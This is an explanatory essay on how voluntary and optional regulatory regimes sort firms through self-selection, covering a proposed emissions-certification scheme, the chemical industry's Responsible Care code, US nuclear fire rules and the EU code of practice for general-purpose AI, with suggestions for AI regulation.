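Before 2000, an owner that kept its unit out of the Acid Rain Program could go on operating it as before, however many others joined. Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, propose a scheme in which staying out becomes more expensive as cleaner firms join. It suits cases where the government knows an industry's total emissions but not each firm's share. A firm may pay to have its emissions certified and then be taxed on them. Uncertified firms pay a tax on their output, based on their average emission rate as a group.

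In another invented example, six firms of equal size emit 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 tons. The tax is $100 a ton and certification costs $300. For simplicity, the firms cannot change their output or emissions.

1. The average is 35 tons, so every uncertified firm faces a charge of $3,500. The 30-ton firm would pay $3,000 in tax and $300 for the certificate, a saving of $200. The 10-ton and 20-ton firms save more, and all three certify.
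2. The remaining firms average 50 tons, and the charge rises to $5,000. The 40-ton firm can now save $700, so it certifies too.
3. The last two firms average 55 tons, and the charge rises to $5,500. The 50-ton firm saves $200 by certifying.

The 60-ton firm is now alone in the pool and pays $6,000. It has no reason to certify, because that would add $300 without lowering its tax, but the government has worked out its emissions by subtraction. Economists call this process *unravelling*. The bakery insurer lost its careful customers in the same way, but here the government wants the clean firms to leave the pool.

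Unravelling stops when the cleanest firm left in the pool would save less in tax than a certificate costs. In this simplified case, a firm certifies only if its emissions are below the pool's average by more than the certification cost divided by the tax rate, which here is 3 tons. If certification cost $1,200, the gap would have to exceed 12 tons. The 10-ton, 20-ton and 30-ton firms would certify over two rounds, and the other three would stay in the pool, with average emissions of 50 tons. If certification cost nothing, every firm's emissions would become known.

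Certifying every firm isn't always best for society. When the 30-ton firm spends $300 on certification to save $500 in tax, the other firms make up the lost tax, and the $300 is a cost to society. Cicala and colleagues show that when certification is costly, the government should add a fee to discourage firms from certifying only to shift tax onto others. Society gains from certification when it changes firms' behaviour, which the example leaves out. Clean firms expand when their tax falls, dirty firms shrink, and certified firms have a reason to cut their emissions. Uncertified firms have almost no reason to cut theirs, because their tax depends on the pool's average.

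### Methane leaks in Texas and New Mexico

Cicala and colleagues apply the idea to methane, a strong greenhouse gas, from oil and gas wells drilled in 2019 in the Permian Basin, which straddles the two states. A few sites leak most of the methane. In one random sample, 15 per cent of sites produced 70 per cent of the emissions. Cicala and colleagues estimate that a tax on output would reduce emissions by only about 4 per cent, because it gives nobody a reason to fix a leak. A tax on each site's own emissions would reduce them by about 80 per cent, or 54 per cent in a more exact calculation that relies on further assumptions about costs.

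In their simulation, about 65 per cent of sites certify in the first round, but this achieves little because these sites leak least and the rest still pay the old charge. The first increase in that charge brings in another 20 per cent of sites and about $300 million of benefits. Complete certification would be worth about $1.2 billion for a single year's wells, or roughly $425,000 a site, compared with certification costs they estimate at no more than about $100,000. A government that certified the first group and never updated the default charge would therefore incur most of the cost and gain almost none of the benefit.

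No government has tested the full scheme on these wells. In 2021 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a methane fee drawn from the proposal, but Congress eventually chose a compulsory fee that used standard leak estimates for each type of equipment. The EU's carbon charge on imports is similar in some ways, since foreign firms can report their own emissions or face a default rate.

The scheme also depends on accurate certificates. If the 50-ton firm in the example obtained a certificate for 20 tons, the government would subtract 20 instead of 50 and charge the last firm for 90 tons, although it emits 60. Knowing the total would not prevent this fraud, but an implausible remainder might expose it. A 2026 investigation by Drilled, Gas Outlook and The Guardian suggested that certificates from MiQ, the largest voluntary methane certifier, may understate emissions. MiQ covers about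 a fifth of American gas production.

### What an AI version would need

An AI regulator that wanted to use unravelling would first need a credible measure of each developer's risk. It could base a charge on successful jailbreaks, which are common enough to count. For catastrophic risks, it would have no accepted measure and no known total from which to subtract the certified developers' share. Scientists can estimate a whole basin's methane emissions from the air, but there is no similar way to estimate the total chance of an AI disaster.

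Regulators should measure current risk rather than improvement on the past. Suppose a regulator rewarded developers for reducing successful jailbreaks below last year's rate of 100 in 10,000 attempts. A developer whose next model already had a rate of 70 in 10,000 would join and collect the reward without changing anything, as the power plants did.

The default regime would also have to become stricter as safer developers left it. This might be possible without a tax or a known total. Cicala and colleagues point out that a regulator with few inspectors can concentrate them on uncertified firms. If 36 inspectors covered six AI developers equally, each would face six. Once three had certified, the other three would face twelve each, and a moderately safe developer would have more reason to certify. The regulator would have to commit to this in advance and keep enough staff to check that certified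 developers stayed safe.

Developers could escape a stricter default by serving only countries that don't impose it, although harm from their models might still cross borders. Cicala and colleagues find the same problem in trade, where dirty foreign producers can sell to customers outside the taxing country. In their simulation of Brazilian steel exports, a carefully restricted certification scheme achieves nearly three quarters of the benefit of a global carbon tax, but a scheme open to every exporter does slightly worse than an ordinary carbon tariff.

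The cost of certification would also affect which firms remained in the pool. In the six-firm example, a firm as clean as the 10-ton one but a tenth of its size would save only about $250 in tax by certifying, less than the price of a certificate. A small, safe AI developer might stay uncertified for the same reason, unless the regulator charged small developers less for certification.

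## Responsible Care: a voluntary code in the chemical industry

In 1989 the main trade association of American chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice, and required all its members to follow it. Members assessed their own progress, and for more than a decade they did not have to let anyone else check it, whereas power plants in the Acid Rain Program had monitors that measured their emissions. But the law required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions, so researchers can compare the two groups.

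The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, was responding to a sharp decline in the industry's reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one careless company could damage the reputation of the others.

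### What members promised

The code contains ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters from pollution and plant safety to emergency planning with nearby communities. These are process rules. The pollution section, for example, requires companies to keep reducing waste but does not set an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

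Each company rated its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. At first, companies had no deadline for adopting the practices, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how each member was doing, as Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice*. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code. By 2000 it had not expelled any, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other, although some companies had reportedly resigned under pressure.

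The default regime was ordinary environmental law, which applied equally to members and non-members. Membership brought lobbying, technical advice and a better public image. King and Lenox add that it worked as informal insurance. After an accident, a company could cite the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. This protection is worth most to the companies most likely to have an accident, which is a reason to expect adverse selection.

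### Which companies belonged

King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care. They were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

To compare pollution fairly, King and Lenox added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. The weights depended on how large a spill had to be to require emergency action, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated how much a plant with the same number of workers in the same branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below this estimate. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. A company did not score badly just because it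 was large or made an inherently dirty product. They separately measured how dirty its branches of the industry were.

Members were dirtier on both measures. The estimates imply that a company with average characteristics had about a 3 per cent chance of being a member in 1990. The chance was about 5 per cent for an otherwise average company whose pollution score was one standard deviation worse. It was about 9 per cent for one whose lines of business were one standard deviation dirtier, or for one that was one standard deviation larger. Size and line of business therefore predicted membership better than how dirty a company was for its kind.

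It is less clear that the code attracted these companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, count 126 members in 1988, before the code existed, so most of the 1990 members had probably joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test because the code was already a condition of membership. They too were dirtier than non-members, but the estimated effect was about half as large. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies left to avoid association with dirty ones, the way careful bakeries leave the insurer that charges everyone the same price.

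Measurement may also explain part of the difference. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, or produced more per worker, and either would make them look dirtier.

### How fast members improved

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Members and non-members improved at about the same pace until 1989. King and Lenox estimate that non-members' yearly rate of reduction then rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's view that many members were doing almost nothing, and that this cancelled out the efforts of large companies such as DuPont.

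A simple comparison of members with non-members mixes the selection effect with the treatment effect, so slower improvement among members does not prove that the code slowed them down. Members may have had older plants that were harder to clean up, with or without the code.

King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, to try to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies. From 1990, members still appeared to improve more slowly relative to their branch of the industry, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had joined or left, so this comparison rested on little data. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise the data used to track changes in output, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

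Another difficulty is that the code may have affected non-members. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn the attention of activists and other critics to companies outside the programme, which would help to explain why those companies improved faster after 1989. If so, the code did reduce pollution, but mainly at companies that had not signed it.

### Separating the company from the code

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the two effects with *instrumental variables*. An instrument is something that changes a plant's chance of being in the programme but has no other influence on its pollution. They give the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow must do some of the work the code requires anyway, so joining costs it less and it is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated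 to pollution in Louisiana. Researchers can use differences in membership that arise this way to estimate how membership itself affects pollution.

For companies with several plants, the instruments were features of the company's other plants, such as the share of their pollution subject to strict federal standards. For the full sample, the instruments included whether the company had belonged to the association before the code began and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

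The final version of the study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline. Membership also raised pollution relative to plant size by an estimated 15.1 per cent.

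If this estimate is right, the programme suffered from moral hazard as well as any adverse selection. A company that feels protected from criticism has less reason to spend money on cutting emissions. In an earlier version of the study, plants that were already fairly clean were the most likely to pollute more after joining, while some of the dirtiest improved.

However, the size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per worker. Before correcting for self-selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants polluted about 20 per cent more than others with similar observable characteristics. After the correction, the difference was only 3 to 5 per cent and could have been due to chance. On those figures, most of the gap came from which companies joined rather than from the effect of joining.

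The instruments may also affect pollution directly. If Dow develops cleaner equipment for New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana, the pressure in New Jersey reduces pollution in Louisiana whether or not Dow joins. The estimate of the code's effect would include this reduction, making the code look better than it is. Past membership of the association could cause the opposite error. Companies that wanted a lobbyist in 1988 may have had plants that were unusually hard to clean up, and may still have had them in 2001.

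Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for such problems in the earlier version and found none. But the relevant test checks whether the instruments produce consistent estimates, and instruments that share a flaw could produce estimates that are consistent but wrong.

### Fewer accidents

The code seems to have worked better against accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

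The two estimates differ widely, but both favour the code. They also make the pollution result harder to attribute to uncorrected self-selection. If careless companies tended to join and the instruments did not correct for this, one would expect members to have more accidents as well as more pollution.

Reputation may explain why members took more care over accidents than over routine emissions. An explosion makes the news and can harm every chemical company, so members have a reason to help each other prevent one. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major industry crisis, and less after Responsible Care began. The programme therefore seems to have protected companies from each other's mistakes, one of its main purposes, and it could do this without lowering emissions.

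### Expulsion in four trade codes

Other American trade associations wrote codes of their own. Nash describes how four of them treated their members around 2000.

| Code | Must members adopt it? | Outside check | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical manufacturers) | Yes | Optional | Pressure from other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | Compulsory | Expulsion |
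| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile manufacturers) | No, and about a third do | None yet | Little beyond peer pressure |

The distributors' association was the strictest. It suspended several companies that missed its first reporting deadline in 1992, expelled three in 1995 for refusing to submit their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and later expelled nine for refusing an on-site inspection. Many distributors wanted the inspections because manufacturers in Responsible Care had begun auditing them, and one common audit was less trouble than a different one for each manufacturer.

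A compulsory inspection can screen out bad companies before an inspector arrives, because companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. But a small company might also refuse because of the cost. The distributors' association will not name the companies it expelled, so outsiders cannot check whether those companies were worse than the ones that stayed.

This secrecy also weakens the deterrent. Suppose membership of a code costs $100,000 a year in dues and paperwork, and is worth $80,000 to a clean company and $200,000 to a dirty one, which has more criticism to deflect. Without inspections, only the dirty company joins. If an inspection has a 40 per cent chance of catching the dirty company, and the association quietly expels it before it has gained anything, the company still expects a benefit of $120,000, so it joins. If the expulsion is public and costs it a further $100,000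 in lost business, it expects to lose $20,000 and stays out. The clean company may then join, if the code's better reputation makes membership worth more than $100,000 to it.

King and Lenox suggest that a code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who can investigate members and have no stake in protecting them. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that American power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. It has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A power company cannot avoid this threat by resigning from the institute, because the regulator has authority over its reactors anyway.

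### Certification from 2005

The chemical association announced in 2002 that it would require outside certification. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Independent auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox helped the programme to improve.

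Changes in the law gave the association another reason to act. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that government rules covered 13 per cent of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. The default regime now covered most of those activities, so membership no longer distinguished a company much from its competitors.

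*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the published version of their study, uses data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period, and uses instrumental variables to correct for self-selection. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

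One possible reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system rather than its emissions. They check that the company sets goals, measures its progress and corrects its mistakes, but a company can do all this with modest goals. An audit that tested emissions against a fixed limit might have had more effect.

These studies measure whether certification changed members' conduct, not whether it changed who joined. In the 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues built their sample to limit distortion from plants that entered or left the programme around the time of the change. That helps isolate the effect on existing members, but it also removes much of the evidence on selection. Certification could have kept out some bad companies without making the remaining ones cleaner.

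The programme is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. These figures cover members only, so they do not show whether members did better than other companies or whether the code caused the reduction.

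### Codes that cost little to join

In Responsible Care's first decade, a dirty company could join almost as cheaply as a clean one because it did not have to become clean. Membership was therefore a poor signal of low pollution. A regulator or customer who trusted members more than other companies would have rewarded them for being large and in a dirty line of business at least as often as for good conduct.

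Higher dues would not have solved this problem. In the example above, raising the cost of membership from $100,000 to $150,000 makes joining even less attractive to the clean company, while the dirty one still gains $50,000. Like the audit in Fryer's menu, a code has to cost more for a company that behaves badly, and the same is true of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments.

The chemical association could have imposed such a cost by limiting each plant's emissions to the average for its size and branch of the industry. A clean company would have paid almost nothing extra to comply, while a dirty one would have had to cut its emissions or leave the association. King and Lenox calculated rough averages of this kind from emissions reports and data on plant size, so measurement was not the main obstacle. But a trade association depends on its members' dues, and this limit would have fallen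 hardest on the dirtier companies, which were over-represented among its members.

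## Fire rules at US nuclear plants: prescriptive or risk-based

Since 2004, operators of American nuclear reactors have been able to choose between two sets of fire rules. The older, prescriptive set specifies details such as the distance between electrical cables. Under the newer set, an operator works out which fires could endanger the reactor and protects it against those. To switch, the operator must give the regulator a detailed study of the reactor's fire risk. Chemical companies, by contrast, could at first join Responsible Care without any outside check.

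The prescriptive rules followed a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which started when a worker testing for air leaks with a candle set fire to some cables. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), the fire burned for seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and impaired the reactor's cooling systems. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so staff must be able to cool it even if a fire destroys part of the plant. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told operators to protect at least one full set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown.

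### One cable room under both sets of rules

Suppose the main and backup cables for shutting down a reactor run through the same room. The prescriptive rules give the operator three ways to protect them:

- keep the two sets more than 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable between them, and install fire detectors and sprinklers;
- separate them with a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours;
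- enclose one set in a one-hour barrier, and install detectors and sprinklers.

An operator that cannot do any of these can ask for an exemption by showing that other measures make the reactor equally safe. The NRC has granted more than 900 such exemptions. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) describes an operator that found two safety systems only 17½ feet apart. The operator waited eight months for an exemption, although NRC officials thought the safety problem was minor or non-existent.

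The alternative, in section 50.48(c) of the NRC's regulations, is NFPA 805, a standard from the non-profit National Fire Protection Association. It sets performance goals, and the operator can use fire models and a *probabilistic risk assessment* to show that the reactor meets them. The assessment lists what could go wrong and estimates how likely each event is and how much harm it would do.

The table compares two invented rooms, both with detectors and sprinklers. Room B contains electrical equipment that often catches fire, though none of it is between the cables.

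| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two sets of cables | 17½ feet | 25 feet |
| Chance of a serious fire each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the fire destroys both sets | 1.1% | 1% |
| Chance that staff cannot then cool the reactor another way | 5% | 5% |
| Resulting chance of core damage each year | 0.55 in a million | 5 in a million |
| Prescriptive rules | Fails | Passes |

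Room B is about nine times as dangerous as room A, but only room A breaks the prescriptive rules. If a fire in room A would have a 1 per cent chance of destroying both sets of cables when they are 20 feet apart, having them 2½ feet closer adds one chance in 20 million a year of core damage. An operator that has switched to NFPA 805 can make a change without NRC approval if it adds less than one chance in 10 million a year, meets a limit on radioactive releases and keeps adequate safety margins. If room A meets these conditions, the operator can leave it as it is and spend its money on room B.

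### How operators came to break the older rules

Many operators protected their cables with a fire-resistant wrap called Thermo-Lag. It passed its manufacturer's tests but failed later ones. In 1992 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency and operators had accepted falsified results. *Fire When Not Ready* (Lochbaum 2015) describes a wrap rated for one hour that failed in less than ten minutes.

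Many operators planned to send workers to run the equipment by hand instead of replacing the wrap or moving the cables. For example, a worker would turn a valve after a fire had destroyed its controls. The prescriptive rules allow these *manual actions* only with the NRC's approval. One site had 15 exemptions covering the 584 manual actions it relied on. But from 2000, inspectors found manual actions without written approval at other reactors. Some operators told the GAO that NRC staff had approved them orally, and others had copied actions that the NRC had approved elsewhere.

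*Fire When Not Ready* (2019), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that has long criticised the NRC, quotes NRC commissioner Gregory Jaczko as saying in 2008 that he didn't think a single plant complied with the rules. In a public reply to the group, the NRC (2013) said that every plant complied, because an approved exemption is not a violation. That defence doesn't cover unapproved manual actions, which the NRC regarded as violations. In 2006 it gave operators until March 2009 to obtain exemptions for these actions or change their plants. Operators could also resolve the problem by switching to NFPA 805.

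### Which operators switched

By May 2008, operators had said they would switch 46 of the country's 104 reactors to the risk-based rules. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, says the agency approved every application and all the transitions are complete. They cover 43 of the 94 reactors now operating, and the NRC expects no more applications.

The process was slow and expensive. The NRC expected each application to take about two years. The dates in the NRC's *List of NFPA 805 Plant Status* show that the 25 applications approved by February 2017 took 24 to 55 months, with a median of about 32. The last two reactors, at the Hatch plant in Georgia, received approval in June 2020. At one of the two plants that tested the process, the expected cost was $5 million to $10 million and the actual cost was $20 million. In 2012, the GAO spoke to representatives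 of six plants that had stayed under the old rules, and all six gave cost as a reason for staying.

Operators with many departures from the prescriptive rules had the most to gain from switching to the risk-based rules. In 2008, the GAO contacted officials responsible for 12 reactors that were switching, and all of them said a main reason was to reduce the number of exemptions they needed. One site with two reactors hoped to eliminate more than 1,200 manual actions.

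In *Fission Stories #98*, the Union of Concerned Scientists goes further, arguing that owners who switched had "implicitly conceded" that they were breaking the 1980 rules, because nobody who complied would spend millions to comply in a different way. This is too strong, since some operators wanted simpler licences or an end to disputes with the NRC that dated from the 1980s. Many also committed to the switch when they expected it to cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars. If an exemption costs $50,000, the site with 15 of them could replace $750,000 of paperwork. That might justify a switch costing $500,000, but not one costing $20 million.

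Many operators with the same problem kept the prescriptive rules. NRC officials estimated in 2008 that about half of the 58 reactors whose operators had not chosen NFPA 805 had no compliance problem with manual actions, which implies that about 29 did. Even if all 46 reactors switching to NFPA 805 had the problem, they made up only about three in five of the reactors that had it. A more exact comparison is difficult because the NRC kept no central record of manual actions or exemptions.

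### The offer of enforcement discretion

The NRC also offered switching operators *enforcement discretion*, a promise not to penalise certain violations. The policy that the NRC (2004) published with the new rule had two parts:

- **Violations discovered during the switch.** The NRC would normally take no action if the operator found the violation through its new fire study, was correcting it, could not have been expected to find it through routine checks and had not broken the rule wilfully.
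- **Violations the operator already knew about.** The operator could postpone permanent repairs until it had switched, if it took temporary precautions and the violation was not in the most serious category. To qualify, it had to declare its intention to switch within six months.

The first part rewards operators for looking for problems. An operator that fears a fine for whatever it finds has a reason not to look. The NRC said it wanted to encourage operators to find subtle violations that routine efforts would probably miss.

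The second part of the offer rewards only operators that have left known violations unrepaired, so it is more likely than the first to cause adverse selection. Suppose an operator needs $10 million of new fire barriers. If its cost of capital is 5 per cent a year, an eight-year delay alone is worth about $3.2 million. The fire study may also show that some of the barriers are unnecessary.

The NRC then made the offer more generous. Discretion originally lasted two years from the operator's declaration and continued during the NRC's review if the operator had applied by then. According to NRC's *Interim Enforcement Policy for Certain Fire Protection Issues* (2011), the agency extended the two years to three in 2006 and added more time in 2008. The 2011 notice tied discretion to a staggered schedule of applications. An operator that changed its mind could also keep discretion for violations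 it had already found if it fixed them under the old rules.

Temporary precautions could therefore last for years. These were often *fire watches*, in which employees patrol the plant looking for signs of fire. Lochbaum complains in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a 2013 briefing copied by the campaign group EFMR, that reactors switching rules got a "free pass". Inspectors saw no reason to re-examine manual actions that they already believed broke the rules, while another plant received a finding for not training its fire brigade to use a lift. The NRC did set some limits. When Duke Energy asked for two more years to comply with NFPA 805, the agency refused because the added risk was at least four times the maximum it would accept.

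### What the fire studies revealed

To switch, an operator had to examine the whole plant for fire hazards and violations. Experts from other operators and consulting firms reviewed its risk assessment, and then the NRC reviewed the application, asked questions and audited the work. This was a stronger check than supervisors gave banks' risk models under Basel II.

The studies produced information that operators arguably should already have had. NRC officials told the GAO that they thought many operators did not know exactly where important cables ran and had to trace them before they could calculate the risk. The studies also led to physical changes. One plant was building a separate control facility from which staff could shut down its reactors if a fire disabled the main circuits. Another installed detectors that sense particles from overheating cables before any smoke appears. At a third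 plant, operators concluded that they no longer needed manual actions in 70 areas, although the NRC had not yet reviewed that analysis.

Some of the risks that the old rules missed were found without NFPA 805. Industry tests in 2001 had already shown that a fire could cause several short circuits almost at once and make safety equipment malfunction in combinations that operators had not planned for. The NRC later required operators that kept the prescriptive rules to address this risk too, with a deadline of November 2012.

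The studies themselves are uncertain, because no American reactor since 1975 has had a fire as serious as the one at Browns Ferry that year, and there is little evidence for estimating how such fires develop. Five of the nine consultants and academics the GAO interviewed thought the NRC's guidance exaggerated the risk. Campaign groups and local officials worried instead that the risk was being understated, and in 2010 they accused the NRC of ignoring fire experts' warnings about the models (Common Dreams, 2010).

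An operator could also get NRC approval before it had found every problem. Within months of Hatch's approval, its operator had discovered circuit breaker problems that required design changes, according to an NRC meeting notice.

### Were the reactors that switched more dangerous?

There seems to be no published comparison of fire risk between the reactors that switched and those that did not. Operators at the six switching plants in the GAO's 2012 sample said the change had made the plants safer, but they had just spent a lot of money on it. The sample was not random, and the GAO did not measure risk in either group.

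Accident records cannot settle the question. Operators reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and according to the NRC none threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. The NRC's general performance ratings don't settle it either, because 92 of the 94 reactors were in the top category in July 2025.

Poor compliance is also an unreliable guide to risk, as the two cable rooms show. In the late 1990s the NRC examined 169 exemptions at 13 reactors and found that only 5 might significantly affect risk. All 169 were approved departures from the rules, so unapproved ones may have been worse.

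The prospect of expensive changes after a fire study could even have kept the most dangerous reactors out of NFPA 805. Suppose two operators each face $12 million of repairs under the prescriptive rules, and a study costs $5 million. The first expects the study to show that most of its violations are harmless and only $2 million of changes are necessary, so it would save $5 million by switching. The second expects the study to reveal $10 million of necessary changes, so it would lose $3 million by switching and keeps the prescriptive rules. NFPA 805 would then attract operators that complied poorly but had fairly safe reactors, and leave the more dangerous reactors under the old rules.

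Some operators did hesitate for a similar reason, telling the GAO in 2008 that the NRC's fire models could force them to spend millions on changes that would add little safety. They may have been right about the models or may have been avoiding an unfavorable result. Operators that did not know where their cables ran would have struggled to predict the result, so this kind of sorting was probably weak.

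The NRC could have compared all the reactors by requiring a fire study for each one. It considered making the new rules compulsory, but it generally cannot impose a requirement that goes beyond adequate protection unless it shows a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Its staff doubted they could show this. They had also warned, when discussing other reactor rules, that making new rules compulsory might make plants under the existing rules look unsafe.

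### Amnesty in exchange for information

Critics saw the new regime as an amnesty. Lochbaum argues that the NRC adopted it to avoid many requests to approve illegal manual actions. He also says that about a third of reactors still met neither set of rules in 2015. The NRC replied to critics in 2013 that operators had spent millions of dollars on analysis and improvements, partly because the agency had given them an incentive to find and correct their own weaknesses. Jaczko, who had been blunt about violations in 2008, praised the new approach in 2010, when the agency approved the first reactor to use it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Harris is first to use new fire protection standards*.

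The evidence supports the critics' claims about delays and the NRC's claims about discoveries. A regulator can still learn from a regime that attracts poor compliers, as long as they cannot complete the switch without an analysis that someone else checks. Here the NRC learned much more from that required analysis than from the decision to switch, because operators had several reasons for switching.

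An AI regulator could offer a similar exchange. A developer that wanted to replace prescribed safeguards with its own would have to submit a full risk analysis to independent reviewers, and would face no penalty for problems the analysis uncovered. Protection from penalties for problems it already knew about should be much narrower and end on a fixed date, even if the review is unfinished. Otherwise, developers that have neglected the most problems would gain the most from applying, and their gain would grow the longer the review took.

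The review would also have to be much faster. A reactor operates for decades, so its fire study can remain useful after a 32-month wait, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. The regulator should also require a simpler version of the analysis from developers that keep the prescribed safeguards. Without it, the regulator would know a lot about the developers that switched but could not tell whether they were more dangerous than the rest.

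## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: signing, partly signing or refusing

AI developers in the European Union do not need approval to use their own methods instead of the EU's code of practice, and their models can stay on the market while the European Commission examines those methods. An American reactor operator, by contrast, needed the regulator's approval before it could replace the prescriptive fire rules with its own analysis. Most large American developers signed the code. xAI signed one of the code's three chapters, Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers have not signed.

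### The code and the alternative

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and says that thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from more than 1,400 participants. The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in the code, five of them on copyright (EPRS, 2025). The transparency and copyright chapters are meant for all developers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter only for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category.

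Signing changes how a developer shows that it has met its legal duties, but not the duties themselves. A signatory with a systemic-risk model sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report and a safety framework, which is the developer's own policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that a developer that has not signed instead sends a report on how it intends to comply.

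A developer that refuses the code has more flexibility in how it complies with the Act. For example, the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code gives signatories two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A developer that refuses the code could telephone the AI Office within hours and send a written report after four days, if it can persuade the Office that this satisfies the Act.

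However, signatories have a lot of freedom. The code tells them to give the people responsible for risk "appropriate resources" and to promote a "healthy risk culture", and two honest companies could read those words very differently. The European Commission's 2026 study of this part of the code includes a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk, the measure that most needed clarifying. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

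The Commission suggests that a developer that refuses to sign the code carry out a *gap analysis*, comparing its own measures with the code's. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says the AI Office expects them to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". On that reading, a developer can choose its own methods but must address everything the code covers. The choice in Europe is thus much narrower than in Fryer's proposal, where one track has an audit and the other has none.

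### What a signature is worth

The European Commission (2025) set out how it would treat the two groups in guidelines that are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

| | Developer that adheres to the code | Developer that uses other means |
|---|---|---|
| What it must show | That it carries out the code's measures | What its own measures are and how they satisfy the Act |
| Main focus of enforcement | Whether it keeps to the code | Whether its own measures are adequate |
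| Requests for information and for access to models | No increase | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
| Fines | The Commission may reduce them for commitments the developer has carried out | No reduction on this ground |

The Commission justifies the extra requests by saying that it will know less about how these developers comply, not that they are more dangerous. This is a sensible basis for the policy because it holds even if refusing the code is unrelated to risk.

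Signatories also gain some influence through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce discusses how to apply the code and may comment on draft guidance. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories had joined by February 2026.

Signatories had more protection in the first year, because the Commission promised to treat them as acting in good faith until August 2026 even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The law firm William Fry warned in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this could create a "two-tier system". The gap was smaller in practice, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules before 2 August 2026. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a developer with only older models had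 less reason to sign early.

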